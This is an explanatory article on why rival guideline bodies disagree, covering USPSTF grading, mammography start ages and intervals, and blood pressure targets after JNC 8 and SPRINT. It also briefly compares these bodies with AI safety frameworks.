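# Conflicting recommendations from rival guideline bodies, in medicine and in AI safety

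## What are guideline bodies, and what counts as a conflict between them?

A guideline is a published set of recommendations for practitioners from a body that has reviewed evidence or consulted experts. Doctors rely on guidelines because they cannot read every trial on every condition. A guideline condenses the research into brief, usable advice, such as which test to offer, to whom, from what age and how often. Any organization that issues guidelines is a guideline body. The United States has dozens of them, none has authority over all the others, and several often address the same question. American bodies have published incompatible recommendations on when to begin mammograms, how far to lower blood pressure and which vaccines to give a child.

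### Who writes guidelines

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is at the center of many of these disputes. It grades preventive care, which includes screening tests, counseling, and medicines that healthy people take to ward off disease. The Department of Health and Human Services created it in 1984. Its 16 volunteer members have traditionally come from primary care, prevention and the study of medical evidence. A second government panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, on vaccines. National agencies also issue advice in their own name, including the CDC on vaccines and Britain's National Health Service on screening. The World Health Organization (WHO) does so internationally.

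Doctors' associations write much of the rest. A specialty society represents doctors in one field, as the American College of Radiology and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists do. General physicians' colleges, such as the American College of Physicians, represent doctors who treat all kinds of adult illness and have to fit advice from many specialties into one appointment. Yaacoub, Chamseddine and colleagues (2023) collected 32 guidelines from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic for *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging*, and professional societies had written 88% of them. Charities such as the American Cancer Society also write guidelines.

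Some doctors want to reserve the word "guideline" for a narrower class of document. In *Breast cancer screening guidelines*, Jhangiani, Philip and Jatoi (2023) argue that a true guideline rests on the highest levels of evidence and sets a standard of care, while a "position statement" may draw on physicians' experience and on observational studies, which follow patients without randomly assigning them to treatments. They think specialty societies should issue only position statements. The societies do not follow this distinction, and the article does not follow it fully either, since its table of "guidelines" includes advice from two societies that rely partly on observational studies.

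### From evidence to a grade

At most guideline bodies, someone reviews the evidence, and a panel then judges it and rates the strength of its own advice. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is a useful example because it documents its procedure in detail. It posts a draft research plan for public comment, and an outside research group called an Evidence-based Practice Center then carries out a systematic review, which is a literature search under rules fixed in advance so that reviewers cannot simply pick the studies they like. The panel invites comment from specialists and the public, but under the USPSTF procedure manual, expert opinion and clinical experience cannot substitute for the reviewed studies.

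The members then make two judgments. One concerns the size of the net benefit, meaning the benefits of a service less its harms. They give most weight to outcomes that a patient would notice, such as pain or death, and less to intermediate ones such as a laboratory value. They also go by absolute rather than relative reductions in risk: a test that cuts deaths from two in 10,000 people to one has halved the risk, but it has spared one person in 10,000. The other judgment concerns certainty, which is roughly how likely the estimate is to survive future studies. Cost plays no part in either. The two judgments together determine the grade:

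| Certainty of net benefit | Substantial benefit | Moderate benefit | Small benefit | No benefit, or net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I statement | I statement | I statement | I statement |

Grade B means doctors should offer the service to everyone in the group the recommendation covers. Grade C means they should offer it to selected patients, based on professional judgment and the patient's preferences. Grade D is a recommendation against the service, and an I statement means the evidence is too weak to support any grade.

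The panel can award a C only when it has at least moderate certainty that the benefit is small. Readers can easily mistake the grade for a sign that the science is unsettled. Even *Against conventional wisdom* (Jensen, Krakow and colleagues, 2013), a paper about the public uproar over one downgrade from B to C, describes the change as a move from certainty to uncertainty, which is what an I statement would have meant.

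The USPSTF needs the votes of two thirds of its current members to pass a grade, or 11 votes on a full panel of 16. Members vote on a draft, post it for public comment, and vote again on the final text. The panel publishes no minority reports, and its minutes record the result of a vote but not the count, so a recommendation can pass with five members opposed and still look unanimous to the public. The USPSTF may also change a grade without a new trial if it has changed its methods or the definition of the grade, or if society has come to value an outcome differently.

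The USPSTF calls for shared decision-making when the balance of benefits and harms depends heavily on what the patient cares about. The doctor and patient discuss the benefits, the harms and the patient's preferences, then choose together, so two patients with the same risk may reasonably choose differently.

### Five kinds of disagreement

Two recommendations conflict when they address the same question, for the same people, and a doctor cannot follow both, or when they differ in how strongly they advise. Much of what looks like conflict between guideline bodies falls short of that definition. Doctors run into five kinds of disagreement:

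1. Opposite direction. Eight of the recommendations on chest imaging that Yaacoub and colleagues studied pointed the other way from the WHO's advice on a matching question.
2. Different strength. In 2009 the USPSTF cut mammograms for women in their forties from a B to a C, while other organizations went on urging them on every woman of that age.
3. Different numerical threshold. The USPSTF and the American College of Radiology both now start mammograms at 40, but the USPSTF advises one every two years and the radiologists one every year.
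4. Different population. One WHO recommendation concerned people with suspected COVID-19 and no symptoms, while another body wrote for people with mild symptoms or none.
5. One body staying silent. Of 22 guidelines on chest imaging, 19 contained nothing that resembled the last of the WHO's recommendations.

Two guideline bodies conflict when they address the same question for the same patients but make recommendations that differ in direction, strength or threshold. It is less clear whether they conflict when only one has made a recommendation, since a doctor who follows it goes against no other body's advice. The USPSTF's I statement, which the task force issues when it finds too little evidence to recommend for or against a service, is a formal version of this silence. MDedge's *These USPSTF recommendations should be on your radar* points out that an I statement does not advise against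 a service, and that other organizations often recommend services that have received one. A patient who hears "insufficient evidence" from one source and "get tested" from another may conclude that the experts have contradicted each other, when one group has made no recommendation.

Recommendations can appear to conflict when they apply to different populations. The American Cancer Society's prostate guideline of November 2026, as HealthDay summarized it in *Guidelines Updated for Prostate Cancer Screening* (2026), advises screening every two years from age 50 for men at average risk, but every year from 45 for Black men and for other men with a strong family history. Two clinics could therefore give different starting ages while following the same guideline. The USPSTF's grades for colorectal cancer screening also vary by age. The Congressional Research Service, in *The United States Preventive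 Services Task Force*, lists a B for adults aged 45 to 49, an A from 50 to 75 and a C after that.

Yaacoub and colleagues did this kind of checking systematically by breaking each recommendation into its population, its intervention, the alternative it was compared with and, where the text gave them, its setting and purpose. They started with 89 recommendations that appeared to address the same matters as the WHO's seven. Only 44 matched a WHO question even partly, so the other 45 could not properly agree or disagree with the WHO. Of the 44, 8 agreed with the WHO in both direction and strength, 28 had the same direction but a different strength, and 8 had a different direction.

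The agreement rate of 8 in 44 probably overstates how much guideline bodies disagree in general, so the study's method carries over to other topics better than the rate does. All but one of the 44 matched the WHO's question only in part, so differences between patients may also explain some of the remaining disagreement. Almost none of the guidelines stated how strong its advice was, so the researchers inferred strength from verbs, taking "should" as strong and "may" as conditional. The guidelines also dated from the first months of a pandemic, and most scored poorly on a standard quality checklist. The researchers hoped to explain the disagreements but lacked the information, partly because the WHO recommendations, whose development they had themselves coordinated, did not report the necessary detail.

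Generalists and specialists also argue over which population a recommendation should cover. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (AcademyHealth, 2026) describes a November 2026 meeting at which three invited experts argued for wider screening. Their case was strongest for people already at elevated risk. The USPSTF advises on people without signs or symptoms of the condition, and its members pressed the experts on whether screening improves long-term outcomes in people not already at elevated risk. The experts acknowledged that the evidence there was limited. A panel and a specialist can both be right in such an exchange because they are considering different populations, but their advice conflicts when a specialty society extends its recommendation to everyone.

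### How a recommendation becomes more than advice

For its first quarter-century the USPSTF could only advise, but the Affordable Care Act of 2010 tied insurance coverage to its grades. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Coverage of preventive health services* requires most private health plans to cover any service graded A or B with no copayment or deductible. The section gives similar force to the vaccine recommendations of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices and to separate federal guidelines on care for women and children. Plans have at least a year after a new recommendation before they must cover the service. They may cover more than the law requires, including services graded C.

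An opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, *Pink ribbons won’t keep mammograms free. Here's what will* (2026), puts the number of privately insured people who rely on the rule at more than 150 million. It also notes that fewer women had mammograms after some Medicare plans began charging copayments for them in the early 2000s. The choice between a B and a C, which on the grid depends on whether the benefit is judged moderate or small, can therefore affect whether a patient gets a bill and whether she gets screened.

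In the 2010 law, Congress defined the USPSTF's current advice on breast screening as its most recent recommendations "other than those issued in or around November 2009". For payment purposes, this set aside the panel's downgrade of mammograms to a C, but it did not change the panel's scientific judgment. The statute behind the USPSTF mentions cost-effectiveness, but the panel has long kept cost out of its grades because, as AcademyHealth explains, an A or B triggers coverage. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, may refuse to pay for a service with a D, according to the USPSTF's *Procedure Manual Appendix I*.

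Employers who objected to the coverage rule sued, arguing that the President must appoint, and the Senate confirm, panel members who have the power to bind insurers. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument six to three because the Secretary of Health and Human Services already supervises the panel. The Secretary can remove members at will and can block a recommendation during the year before it binds insurers, although he cannot order the panel to award an A or a B. The ruling preserved the coverage rule and confirmed how much control a political appointee has over the panel.

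The USPSTF took up no recommendations between March 2025 and November 2026, after the department canceled or postponed a series of meetings. In September 2026 Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. filled half its seats, as KSL reported in *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee*. When the panel met again, some members said department officials had edited a cervical cancer recommendation, according to Washington Post reporting that AcademyHealth cites. Officials told the members the changes were editorial, and the members disagreed.

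Guidelines also influence care in less visible ways. Insurers and public programs score doctors and health plans on quality measures, such as the share of eligible women who have had a recent mammogram, and whoever writes the measure has to choose which body's age range to use. Hospitals program electronic records to prompt a doctor when a patient is due for a test, and a doctor who sees the prompt may never learn that another body advises differently. The USPSTF distributes its recommendations through its own app, Prevention TaskForce. In malpractice suits, lawyers can cite a guideline as evidence of accepted practice.

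AI has gained its own guideline bodies, most of them since 2023. Companies that build the most capable models publish frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for testing those models and responding if they prove dangerous. Standards bodies, such as the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), write documents on managing AI risk. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes that test advanced models and publish guidance. As in medicine, more than one body advises the same practitioners on the same questions, but a developer's framework is advice to itself. AI safety practices also have much thinner evidence behind them, with no body of trials comparable to the nine randomized trials of mammography that Jhangiani and colleagues count. Even with those trials, the panels that review them still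 disagree.

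## At what age should mammograms start, and why do American bodies disagree?

The American bodies that advise on mammograms all recommend them for women aged 50 to 74. They disagree about women in their forties, and about whether the added benefit of having a mammogram every year instead of every two years justifies the extra tests. As of November 2026, no two of the five bodies compared below recommend quite the same schedule for a woman turning 40.

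### From a B to a C and back again

Before 2009 the USPSTF gave a B to a mammogram every one or two years from age 40. Health educators had reduced this to the slogan of a yearly mammogram from 40, and Jensen and colleagues credit such simple messages with raising the share of women over 40 who followed the advice from 29% in 1987 to 70.4% in 2000. In 2009 the panel kept the B for women aged 50 to 74, now every two years, and gave women aged 40 to 49 a C. The campaigns had left out doubts about mammograms that the panel's members knew of. Because most of the public did not know of these doubts, the new grade looked like a reversal, and advocates who had personally endorsed the old advice felt betrayed.

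In 2015, the American Cancer Society raised its recommended starting age for yearly mammograms from 40 to 45, while leaving women free to start at 40 and to switch to every other year from 55. Robert Smith, the society's expert on early detection, says in AP's *When should you get a mammogram?* (May 2026) that it did so because breast cancer is more common at 45 to 49 than in the early forties, with a rate closer to that at 50 to 54. The USPSTF has always graded ages 40 to 49 as one group.

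In 2016 the USPSTF repeated its 2009 position almost unchanged, with screening every two years from 50 to 74 and an individual decision in the forties. Its reviewers had pooled the randomized trials by age, and their results recur in the US Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Breast Cancer* (2024):

| Age | Trials | Reduction in breast cancer deaths | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
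| 39–49 | 9 | 12% | 0% to 27% |
| 50–59 | 7 | 14% | 3% to 32% |
| 60–69 | 5 | 33% | 17% to 46% |
| 70–74 | 3 | 20% | 49% reduction to 28% increase |

In trials, screening cut breast cancer deaths by about the same proportion for women in their forties as for women in their fifties. But fewer women in their forties get the disease, so screening them prevents fewer deaths. The confidence interval for deaths prevented in the younger group also reaches zero. Researchers began enrolling women in these trials more than 30 years ago, and none of the trials showed a difference in deaths from all causes.

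The panel posted a new draft in May 2023 and made it final on April 30, 2024. It now gave a B grade to a mammogram every two years for all women aged 40 to 74. The change followed a faster rise in new diagnoses of invasive breast cancer among women aged 40 to 49, which averaged 2.0% a year between 2015 and 2019, and new computer models that the panel had commissioned. The panel was also concerned about Black women, who are about 40% more likely than White women to die of breast cancer. Its reviewers found no new study with an unscreened comparison group, and no randomized trial that compared starting ages.

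Two years later, on April 17, 2026, the American College of Physicians (ACP) published *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females* (Qaseem, Harrod and colleagues, 2026), which instead advises mammograms every two years from 50 to 74. For women aged 40 to 49, it advises shared decision-making, followed by a mammogram every two years if the woman wants one. According to NEJM Clinician, ACP reaffirmed its 2019 position after looking at the systematic reviews behind the USPSTF's advice and behind Canadian and European guidelines.

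The USPSTF's 2024 recommendation is still in force. The panel discussed cervical cancer, alcohol use and perinatal depression at its meeting on November 19 and 20, 2026, and AcademyHealth mentions no discussion of breast screening. The panel's new members include a radiologist, and Stein (2026), in *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members on federal task force*, reported fears that specialists will recommend more mammograms than women need.

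### The schedules now in force

| Body | Start | Interval | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPSTF (2024) | 40 | Every two years | 74, with an I statement from 75 |
| ACP (2026) | 50, or 40–49 if the woman chooses it after discussion | Every two years | Discuss stopping from 75, or earlier if life expectancy is limited |
| American Cancer Society | 45, with the option of 40 | Yearly to 54, then every two years or yearly | No set age while the woman is healthy |
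| American College of Radiology | 40, after a risk assessment by 25 | Yearly | No set age, and it supports screening past 74 |
| American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (2024) | 40 | Every one or two years, by shared decision | At least 75, then by shared decision |

The American College of Radiology publishes its advice to patients in *Mammography Saves Lives*. In October 2024, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists joined the groups that recommend starting mammograms at 40. Until then, it had told doctors to offer them from 40 and to begin no later than 50.

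Different patient populations explain little of this disagreement. The USPSTF and ACP both exclude women who have had breast cancer or a high-risk lesion, who carry a mutation such as BRCA1 or BRCA2 that greatly raises the risk of breast cancer, or who had high-dose chest radiation when young. For a 42-year-old woman with no symptoms and none of these risk factors, the USPSTF recommends screening, while ACP advises her doctor to ask her first whether she wants it.

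An average-risk woman who follows the radiologists' schedule exactly has a mammogram every year from 40 to 74, for a total of 35. Under the USPSTF's schedule she has one every two years over the same ages, for a total of 18. Under ACP's advice she has 13 if she waits until 50, or 18 if she and her doctor decide to start at 40. The cancer society's schedule is yearly from 45 to 54, after which she can switch to every other year, for a total of 20 by age 74, or stay with yearly screening, for a total of 30. Moving the start from 50 to 40 adds only 5 mammograms at a two-year interval, while screening every year instead of every two years from age 40 adds 17, though most of the public argument concerns the starting age.

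The bodies also disagree on when to stop, and the evidence there is weaker still, because no randomized trial of breast screening included women of 75 or older. The USPSTF had models that showed some benefit past 74 and a study of Medicare claims from just over a million women. Researchers used the claims to imitate a trial, comparing women who stopped at 70 with women who continued yearly mammograms. Between 70 and 74, continuing was associated with a 22% lower risk of dying of breast cancer. From 75 to 84, it made no difference to deaths, but over eight years doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 5.8% of the women who continued and 3.9% of those who stopped. Some of the extra cancers would probably never have caused trouble. The USPSTF concluded that it could not recommend for or against screening at 75 or older. The American Cancer Society bases its advice on health instead of age and sees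 no reason for a healthy woman to stop.

### Benefits and harms per 1,000 women

Since no trial compared a start at 40 with a start at 50, the US Preventive Services Task Force relied on six teams of modelers. Each team simulated the lives of a large group of women under different screening schedules, assuming that every woman attends every appointment. The task force published the median of the six results for screening every two years with 3D mammography, which builds an image of the breast in thin layers. The figures below are per 1,000 women over a lifetime, and the last column is calculated by subtraction except where noted.

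| Per 1,000 women | Start at 50 | Start at 40 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,208 | 16,116 | 4,908 |
| Breast cancer deaths averted | 6.7 | 8.2 | 1.3 (see note) |
| Years of life gained | 120.8 | 165.2 | 44.4 |
| False-positive results | 873 | 1,376 | 503 |
| Overdiagnosed cancers | 12 | 14 | 2 |

Subtracting 6.7 from 8.2 gives 1.5, but the panel uses 1.3 because it calculated the difference within each of the six models and then took the median. In the models, starting at 45 averted 7.5 deaths, which falls between the results for the other two starting ages.

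A false-positive result is an abnormal mammogram in a woman who turns out not to have cancer. She is called back for more images and sometimes a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for testing. Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. Doctors can't tell which cancers these are, so they treat them like any others, with surgery, radiation or drugs. The amount of overdiagnosis is also very uncertain. Estimates from the six models ranged from 4 to 37 overdiagnosed cancers per 1,000 women who start at 40.

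Starting at 40 requires 3,300 to 3,800 more mammograms and produces 335 to 390 more false positives for each additional death averted, depending on whether it averts 1.5 or 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women. The average gain across all 1,000 women is about 16 days of life, but almost all of it goes to the one or two women whose deaths screening prevents, and they gain about 30 years each. The case for starting at 40 depends heavily on these large individual gains, since a woman who dies of breast cancer in her forties or fifties loses far more of her life than one who dies of it at 80.

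The choice between relative and absolute figures matters here as much as in grading. OncLive's *Final USPSTF Recommendation Statement Advises Women Begin Receiving Mammograms at 40 Years Old* gives the panel's estimate that starting at 40 could save 19% more lives. In absolute terms, that is 1.3 more deaths averted on top of 6.7, and a woman could reasonably react quite differently to the two figures.

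The panel's summary table omits biopsies, but the panel reported rates from a network of American mammography registries. Over ten years of 3D screening, 6.6% of women screened every two years had a biopsy that found no cancer, compared with 11.2% of those screened every year. The chance of at least one false-positive result over the same period was 35.7% with screening every two years and 49.6% with yearly screening.

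Four teams modeled screening for Black women separately and estimated that starting at 40 instead of 50 would avert 1.8 more deaths per 1,000, compared with 1.3 for all women, with somewhat fewer false positives. Trentham-Dietz (2024), the modeling paper published with the USPSTF's statement, concluded that screening Black women yearly from 40 to 49 and every two years after that would narrow the gap in deaths at a similar ratio of benefit to harm. The panel did not adopt that schedule because it found no trial or observational study in which yearly screening reduced deaths compared with screening every two years in any group of women. It also doubted that more mammograms alone would close the gap. Black women already report having mammograms at least as often as other women (84.5% against 78% in the previous two years), but they are more likely to have tumors that mammograms detect less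 readily and to face delays in follow-up and treatment.

### Why ACP still leaves the forties to the patient

The American College of Physicians (ACP) does not dispute that a mammogram would help some women in their forties live longer, but it judges that the harms may outweigh the uncertain benefits before 50. Its press release *New guidance from ACP* (2026) lists the harms as false positives and the distress they cause, overdiagnosis, overtreatment, further testing and radiation. Carolyn Crandall, who chaired the ACP report, told AP that there is "a narrower balance" between benefit and harm at 40 to 49.

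The trials support this view, since the estimate for women in their forties only just excludes an increase in deaths and is now decades old. The 2024 upgrade also depended on simulations that assumed perfect attendance. But ACP's position is weakened by the rise in breast cancer among women in their forties since the trials. If mammograms still cut deaths by 12%, they would avert more deaths now that the starting risk is higher. The uncertainty about the benefit also means it could be larger than estimated as well as smaller.

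Much of the gap between the two panels comes from how they weigh the same benefits and harms. The USPSTF rated the benefit as moderate and the harms as small. ACP reviewed much the same evidence but would not say that most women would accept several hundred false alarms for each death averted. Trials and models cannot settle that question, because the answer depends on how much a woman minds a false alarm. Some women would accept any number of callbacks to lower their risk slightly, while others would consider a biopsy that finds no cancer, or treatment for a harmless tumor, a serious harm. In practice the disagreement is narrower than headlines make it seem, because a woman of 42 who wants a mammogram gets one under either guideline, at the same interval. Most private insurers must pay for it, since the coverage requirement is based on the USPSTF's grade and not ACP's advice.

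### The radiologists' reply

The American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging objected at once, calling ACP's information "outdated and hyperbolic" in a joint statement reprinted in The ASCO Post's *ACP Issues Controversial New Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines*. Their five main claims concern total deaths, the effect of regular screening, screening interval, false alarms and overdiagnosis, and women from minority groups. They also disagree in part with the USPSTF. In CBS News's *How technology is changing the detection of breast cancer*, Rachel Brem, a radiologist who also works with a company that makes AI software for reading mammograms, called advice to screen every two years, from 40 or from 50, "a travesty".

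The societies write that screening only women aged 50 to 74 every other year, "as called for by ACP", may cause up to 10,000 additional breast cancer deaths a year in the United States. They don't show how they calculated this number, which is almost a quarter of the estimated 43,170 American women who died of breast cancer in 2023. About 2.2 million women turn 40 each year. If they all waited until 50 instead of having a mammogram every two years from 40, the models' figure of 1.3 deaths per 1,000 women would come to a little under 3,000 additional deaths a year in the long run.

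To reach 10,000 deaths, the radiologists' schedule would have to avert about 11 deaths per 1,000 women, compared with 6.7 for a mammogram every two years from 50 to 74. Yearly screening that continued past 74 might do that in a model where every woman attends every year, but only 78% of women report having had a mammogram in the past two years. The 10,000 figure also wrongly assumes that ACP tells doctors to refuse mammograms to women in their forties or over 74. The real number depends on how many women decline after discussing it with their doctors, which nobody knows yet. It is probably well below 3,000 and could not plausibly be 10,000.

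The societies point out that the American death rate from breast cancer has fallen by 40% since mammograms became common in the 1980s, and that regularly screened women have a 47% lower risk of dying of breast cancer within 20 years of diagnosis. Treatment also improved greatly over those decades, and AP attributes most of the fall in deaths to it. The 47% comes from comparing women who attended screening with women who did not, and the two groups tend to differ in health and habits. Randomized trials found a much smaller benefit. An updated analysis of three Swedish trials put the reduction at 15% for women aged 40 to 74. Trial researchers count every woman they invite, including those who never come, so 15% understates the benefit of attending, but correcting for this is unlikely to raise it to 47%.

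The radiologists have a stronger case for screening every year rather than every two than they do about the 10,000 deaths, though the evidence is thin on both sides. The US Preventive Services Task Force found no randomized trial comparing yearly with two-yearly screening that followed women long enough to count deaths. The nearest is a Finnish study of 14,765 women in their forties, begun in 1985, which invited women born in even years annually and women born in odd years every third year. Deaths from breast cancer were similar in the two groups. In a larger trial of 76,022 women, cancers found in the yearly group were no smaller and no less advanced than those in the three-yearly group. The best evidence for yearly screening comes from registry data on 15,440 women. Premenopausal women whose mammograms were two years apart were 28% more likely to have a cancer at stage IIB or beyond than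 those screened yearly, and most women in their forties are premenopausal. However, the researchers tested many subgroups without adjusting for the number of tests, and the lower end of the confidence interval was an increase of only 1%.

Both sides also draw on the same family of models. In *Breast Cancer Screening With Mammography*, modelers concluded that screening every two years from 40 or 45 to 79 gained more per mammogram than most yearly schedules. Radiologists focus on the total lives saved in such models, which is highest when women have the most mammograms. Debra Monticciolo, lead author of a 2024 reanalysis, argued in AJMC's *Annual Breast Cancer Screening Should Begin at Age 40 Years, Study Finds* that yearly screening from 40 to 79 brings a "tremendous" gain and that the chance of harm from each exam is low.

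Counting harm per exam favors the yearly schedule. According to the USPSTF's models, yearly screening from 40 to 74 produces about 50% more false positives than screening every two years, but involves nearly twice as many mammograms. A woman's chance of a false positive at any one visit is about a quarter lower with yearly screening, while her expected lifetime number rises from about 1.4 to about 2. Carol Mangione, a physician who has chaired the USPSTF, also told OncLive that yearly screening over those ages produces at least two false positives per woman. A patient deciding on a schedule needs the lifetime figure because she is choosing all the visits together.

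**False alarms and overdiagnosis.** The societies say that most women with a false positive need only another scan and that the anxiety soon passes. The registry figures support the first claim. Over ten years of yearly screening, about half of women have a false alarm and about one in nine has an unnecessary biopsy, so more than three quarters of those with a false alarm avoid a biopsy. For the rest, the harm includes a biopsy as well as a second appointment.

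The societies estimate that 10% of cancers or less are overdiagnosed. The panel estimated 11% to 19%, based on trials that left the comparison group unscreened at the end. The ranges are close, and either could be right. The radiologists add that cancers found by screening do not disappear if left alone, but a slow cancer that remains for 20 years is still an overdiagnosis if the woman dies of something else first.

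**Women from minority groups.** The societies write that a third of breast cancers among Asian, Black and Hispanic women occur before 50, so starting at 50 could raise deaths in those groups. The modeling supports a greater benefit from an early start for Black women. But the share of cancers found before 50 is a poor measure of a woman's risk, because it is also high in any group with many young women. ACP's approach depends on doctors raising race and family history with each patient, which busy doctors may not do.

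The societies also ask ACP to defer to doctors who diagnose and treat breast cancer. They claim the USPSTF and the American Cancer Society agree that yearly screening from 40 saves the most lives. Even if so, neither recommends it for every woman, because both weigh harms against the lives saved.

The bodies also disagree about dense breasts, which nearly half of women over 40 have. Dense breasts contain more glandular tissue, which makes tumors harder to see. ACP advises doctors to consider adding 3D mammography but not to add ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The radiologists want more than 3D mammography. The USPSTF gives an I statement on adding ultrasound or MRI, meaning the evidence is insufficient, because it found no studies that tracked illness or death in these women.

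### Starting by risk instead of age

Doctors have used age as a stand-in for risk because they have had few better ways to estimate it. Laura Esserman, a breast cancer researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, led a trial called WISDOM that sorted women into four risk groups using genetic tests, age, breast density, health history and lifestyle. Women at low risk waited until 50 to start screening, women at average risk had a mammogram every other year, and women at elevated risk had one every year. Women at the highest risk had a mammogram and an MRI every year. Esserman's team reported in JAMA that, among nearly 46,000 women, screening by risk worked as well as a yearly mammogram for everyone.

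The trial compared risk-based screening with the radiologists' schedule, so it cannot show whether the USPSTF or ACP is right about the average woman of 40. It is relevant to ACP's advice to discuss risk with each patient first. According to AP, about 30% of the women whose genes put them at higher risk reported no relatives with breast cancer, so a doctor who relies on family history would judge them to be at average risk.

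## Why do blood pressure targets differ?

Doctors record blood pressure as two numbers in millimeters of mercury (mm Hg), the systolic pressure when the heart beats and the diastolic pressure between beats. Treatment aims to bring a patient's blood pressure below a target. For a 72-year-old with high blood pressure (hypertension), American doctors can now choose among targets of 150/90, 140/90 and 130/80, each from a respected panel. Until 2013 they had a single national guideline.

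### One committee, 1977–2003

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a federal agency, sponsored seven reports on high blood pressure between 1977 and 2003. A panel from many specialties, the Joint National Committee (JNC), wrote each one. *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time* (Flacco, Minoia and colleagues, 2026) traces how the thresholds and targets fell. In 1977 the committee defined hypertension by diastolic pressure alone, as 90 or above, and generally reserved drugs for people at 105 or above. By 1993 it used both systolic and diastolic pressure and aimed for under 140/90. The seventh report (JNC 7), in 2003, kept that target for most patients but set a lower one of under 130/80 for people with diabetes or kidney disease.

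The Joint National Committee's earlier reports on blood pressure were consensus documents. The panel that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute appointed to write the eighth report (JNC 8) was the first in the United States to grade each blood pressure recommendation by the quality of its evidence. Its stricter rules led it to set a higher target for older people.

### The split

In 2013, when the eighth report was well under way, the NHLBI abruptly handed it to two specialty societies, the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA) (Lin, 2022, *AAFP Publishes Practice Guideline With Blood Pressure Targets for Adults With Hypertension*). The panel members published their guideline on their own in JAMA that December. One of the panel's co-chairs later explained in *The problem with blood pressure guidelines* (2018) that the panel did not want to give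 editorial control to the governing boards of associations that might have conflicts of interest.

The panel kept the target of under 140/90 for adults under 60 but raised it to under 150/90 for those 60 and older. It gave its top grade to the recommendation to start drugs at 150 systolic in older people, because trials supported that threshold. It had no comparable trials of systolic pressure in younger adults, so it kept 140 based on expert opinion.

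Five of the 17 members disagreed and published a dissent in another journal in January 2014. Their lead author, Jackson Wright, gave their reasons in NEJM's *Minority Report* (2014). Half of the Americans on treatment already had a systolic pressure of 136 or lower, so doctors who followed the new target might cut back drugs that were working. Deaths from heart disease and stroke had been falling along with blood pressure, and twice as fast in people over 60 as in younger people. The dissenters also objected that the panel had set the lower target for people under 60, even though two trials supported a target below 140 in people over 60 and none did in the younger group.

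The cardiology societies in effect sided with the dissenters, announcing that they still regarded JNC 7 as the national standard and would write a replacement. *For hypertension, how low to go?* (I.M. Matters, 2014) reported that the American and International Societies of Hypertension also stayed at 140, allowing 150 for frail people aged 80 or older. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) endorsed the JNC 8 panel's guideline, so by early 2014 a doctor could cite a respected source for either target.

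### What SPRINT found

The largest new evidence came in 2015 from the Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial (SPRINT), whose first author was the same Jackson Wright. Researchers randomly assigned 9,361 Americans to a systolic target of under 120 or under 140. According to *Lipids, blood pressure and kidney update 2015*, participants were at least 50, had a systolic pressure of 130 to 180 and were at increased risk of heart disease. Their average age was 68, and 28% were 75 or older. The researchers excluded people with diabetes, a past stroke or recent heart failure. *24-Hour Blood Pressure Variability Via Ambulatory Monitoring and Risk for Probable Dementia* reports that they also excluded nursing-home residents and people with dementia.

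After a year, the average systolic pressure was 121 in the intensive group and 136 in the standard group. Reaching the lower pressure took about one extra drug per person (2.8 against 1.8). The researchers stopped the trial early, after a median of 3.26 years, because the intensive group was doing better. *Review of Blood Pressure Control in Vulnerable Older Adults* reports that this group had a 25% lower rate of a combined outcome (heart attack, other acute coronary trouble, stroke, heart failure or death from cardiovascular disease) and a 27% lower rate of death from any cause. Participants aged 75 and over gained at least as much, with reductions of 34% and 33%.

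The absolute numbers come from *BP Target Should Be a Shared Decision That Balances Benefits and Harms* (Ebell and Slawson, 2025), an editorial in the AAFP's journal. The editorial gives the number of people doctors would have to treat intensively for one person to benefit or be harmed. The table converts these to events per 1,000 people over 3.3 years.

| Outcome | People treated per event | Change per 1,000 |
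|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 83 | 12 fewer |
| Heart failure | 125 | 8 fewer |
| Acute kidney injury or failure | 62 | 16 more |
| Low blood pressure | 100 | 10 more |
| Electrolyte abnormality | 142 | 7 more |
| Fainting | 200 | 5 more |

Heart attacks and strokes, taken separately, did not differ significantly between the groups. Serious adverse events overall were about as common with intensive treatment (38.3%) as without it (37.1%), according to *ACC/AHA Hypertension Guideline*, a 2018 editorial in the same journal.

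The table lists more harms than benefits, but adding up the rows would be misleading, because twelve fewer deaths matter more than seven abnormal blood tests and one person can appear in several rows. About 45 people in every 1,000 died in the standard group and about 33 in the intensive group, a difference of 12 deaths, or 27%. For a high-risk person who resembles the participants, that is a substantial benefit by the standards of preventive medicine, and several times larger than the lifetime gain the models estimate from starting mammograms at 40 instead of 50.

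SPRINT is much weaker evidence about people it left out, and it can't show what an intensive target does for a healthy 40-year-old. The trial was also stopped early for benefit, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

### Why the way of measuring matters

SPRINT's staff measured blood pressure far more carefully than most clinics do. A patient sat alone in a quiet room for five minutes, then an automatic cuff took three readings on a bare arm, a minute apart, and the trial used the average. Ebell and Slawson say this takes 8 to 10 minutes or more per patient, and they cite a study in which only 4% of practices used every recommended step.

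Measuring over a sleeve, using the wrong cuff size, taking only one reading and positioning the arm badly are common shortcuts that each add 4 to 8 mm Hg to the systolic reading. Among 3,074 SPRINT participants, more than 80% of the readings from routine clinic visits were higher than the trial's readings. Ebell and Slawson estimate that 140/90 in a typical clinic may correspond to 130/80 under the SPRINT procedure.

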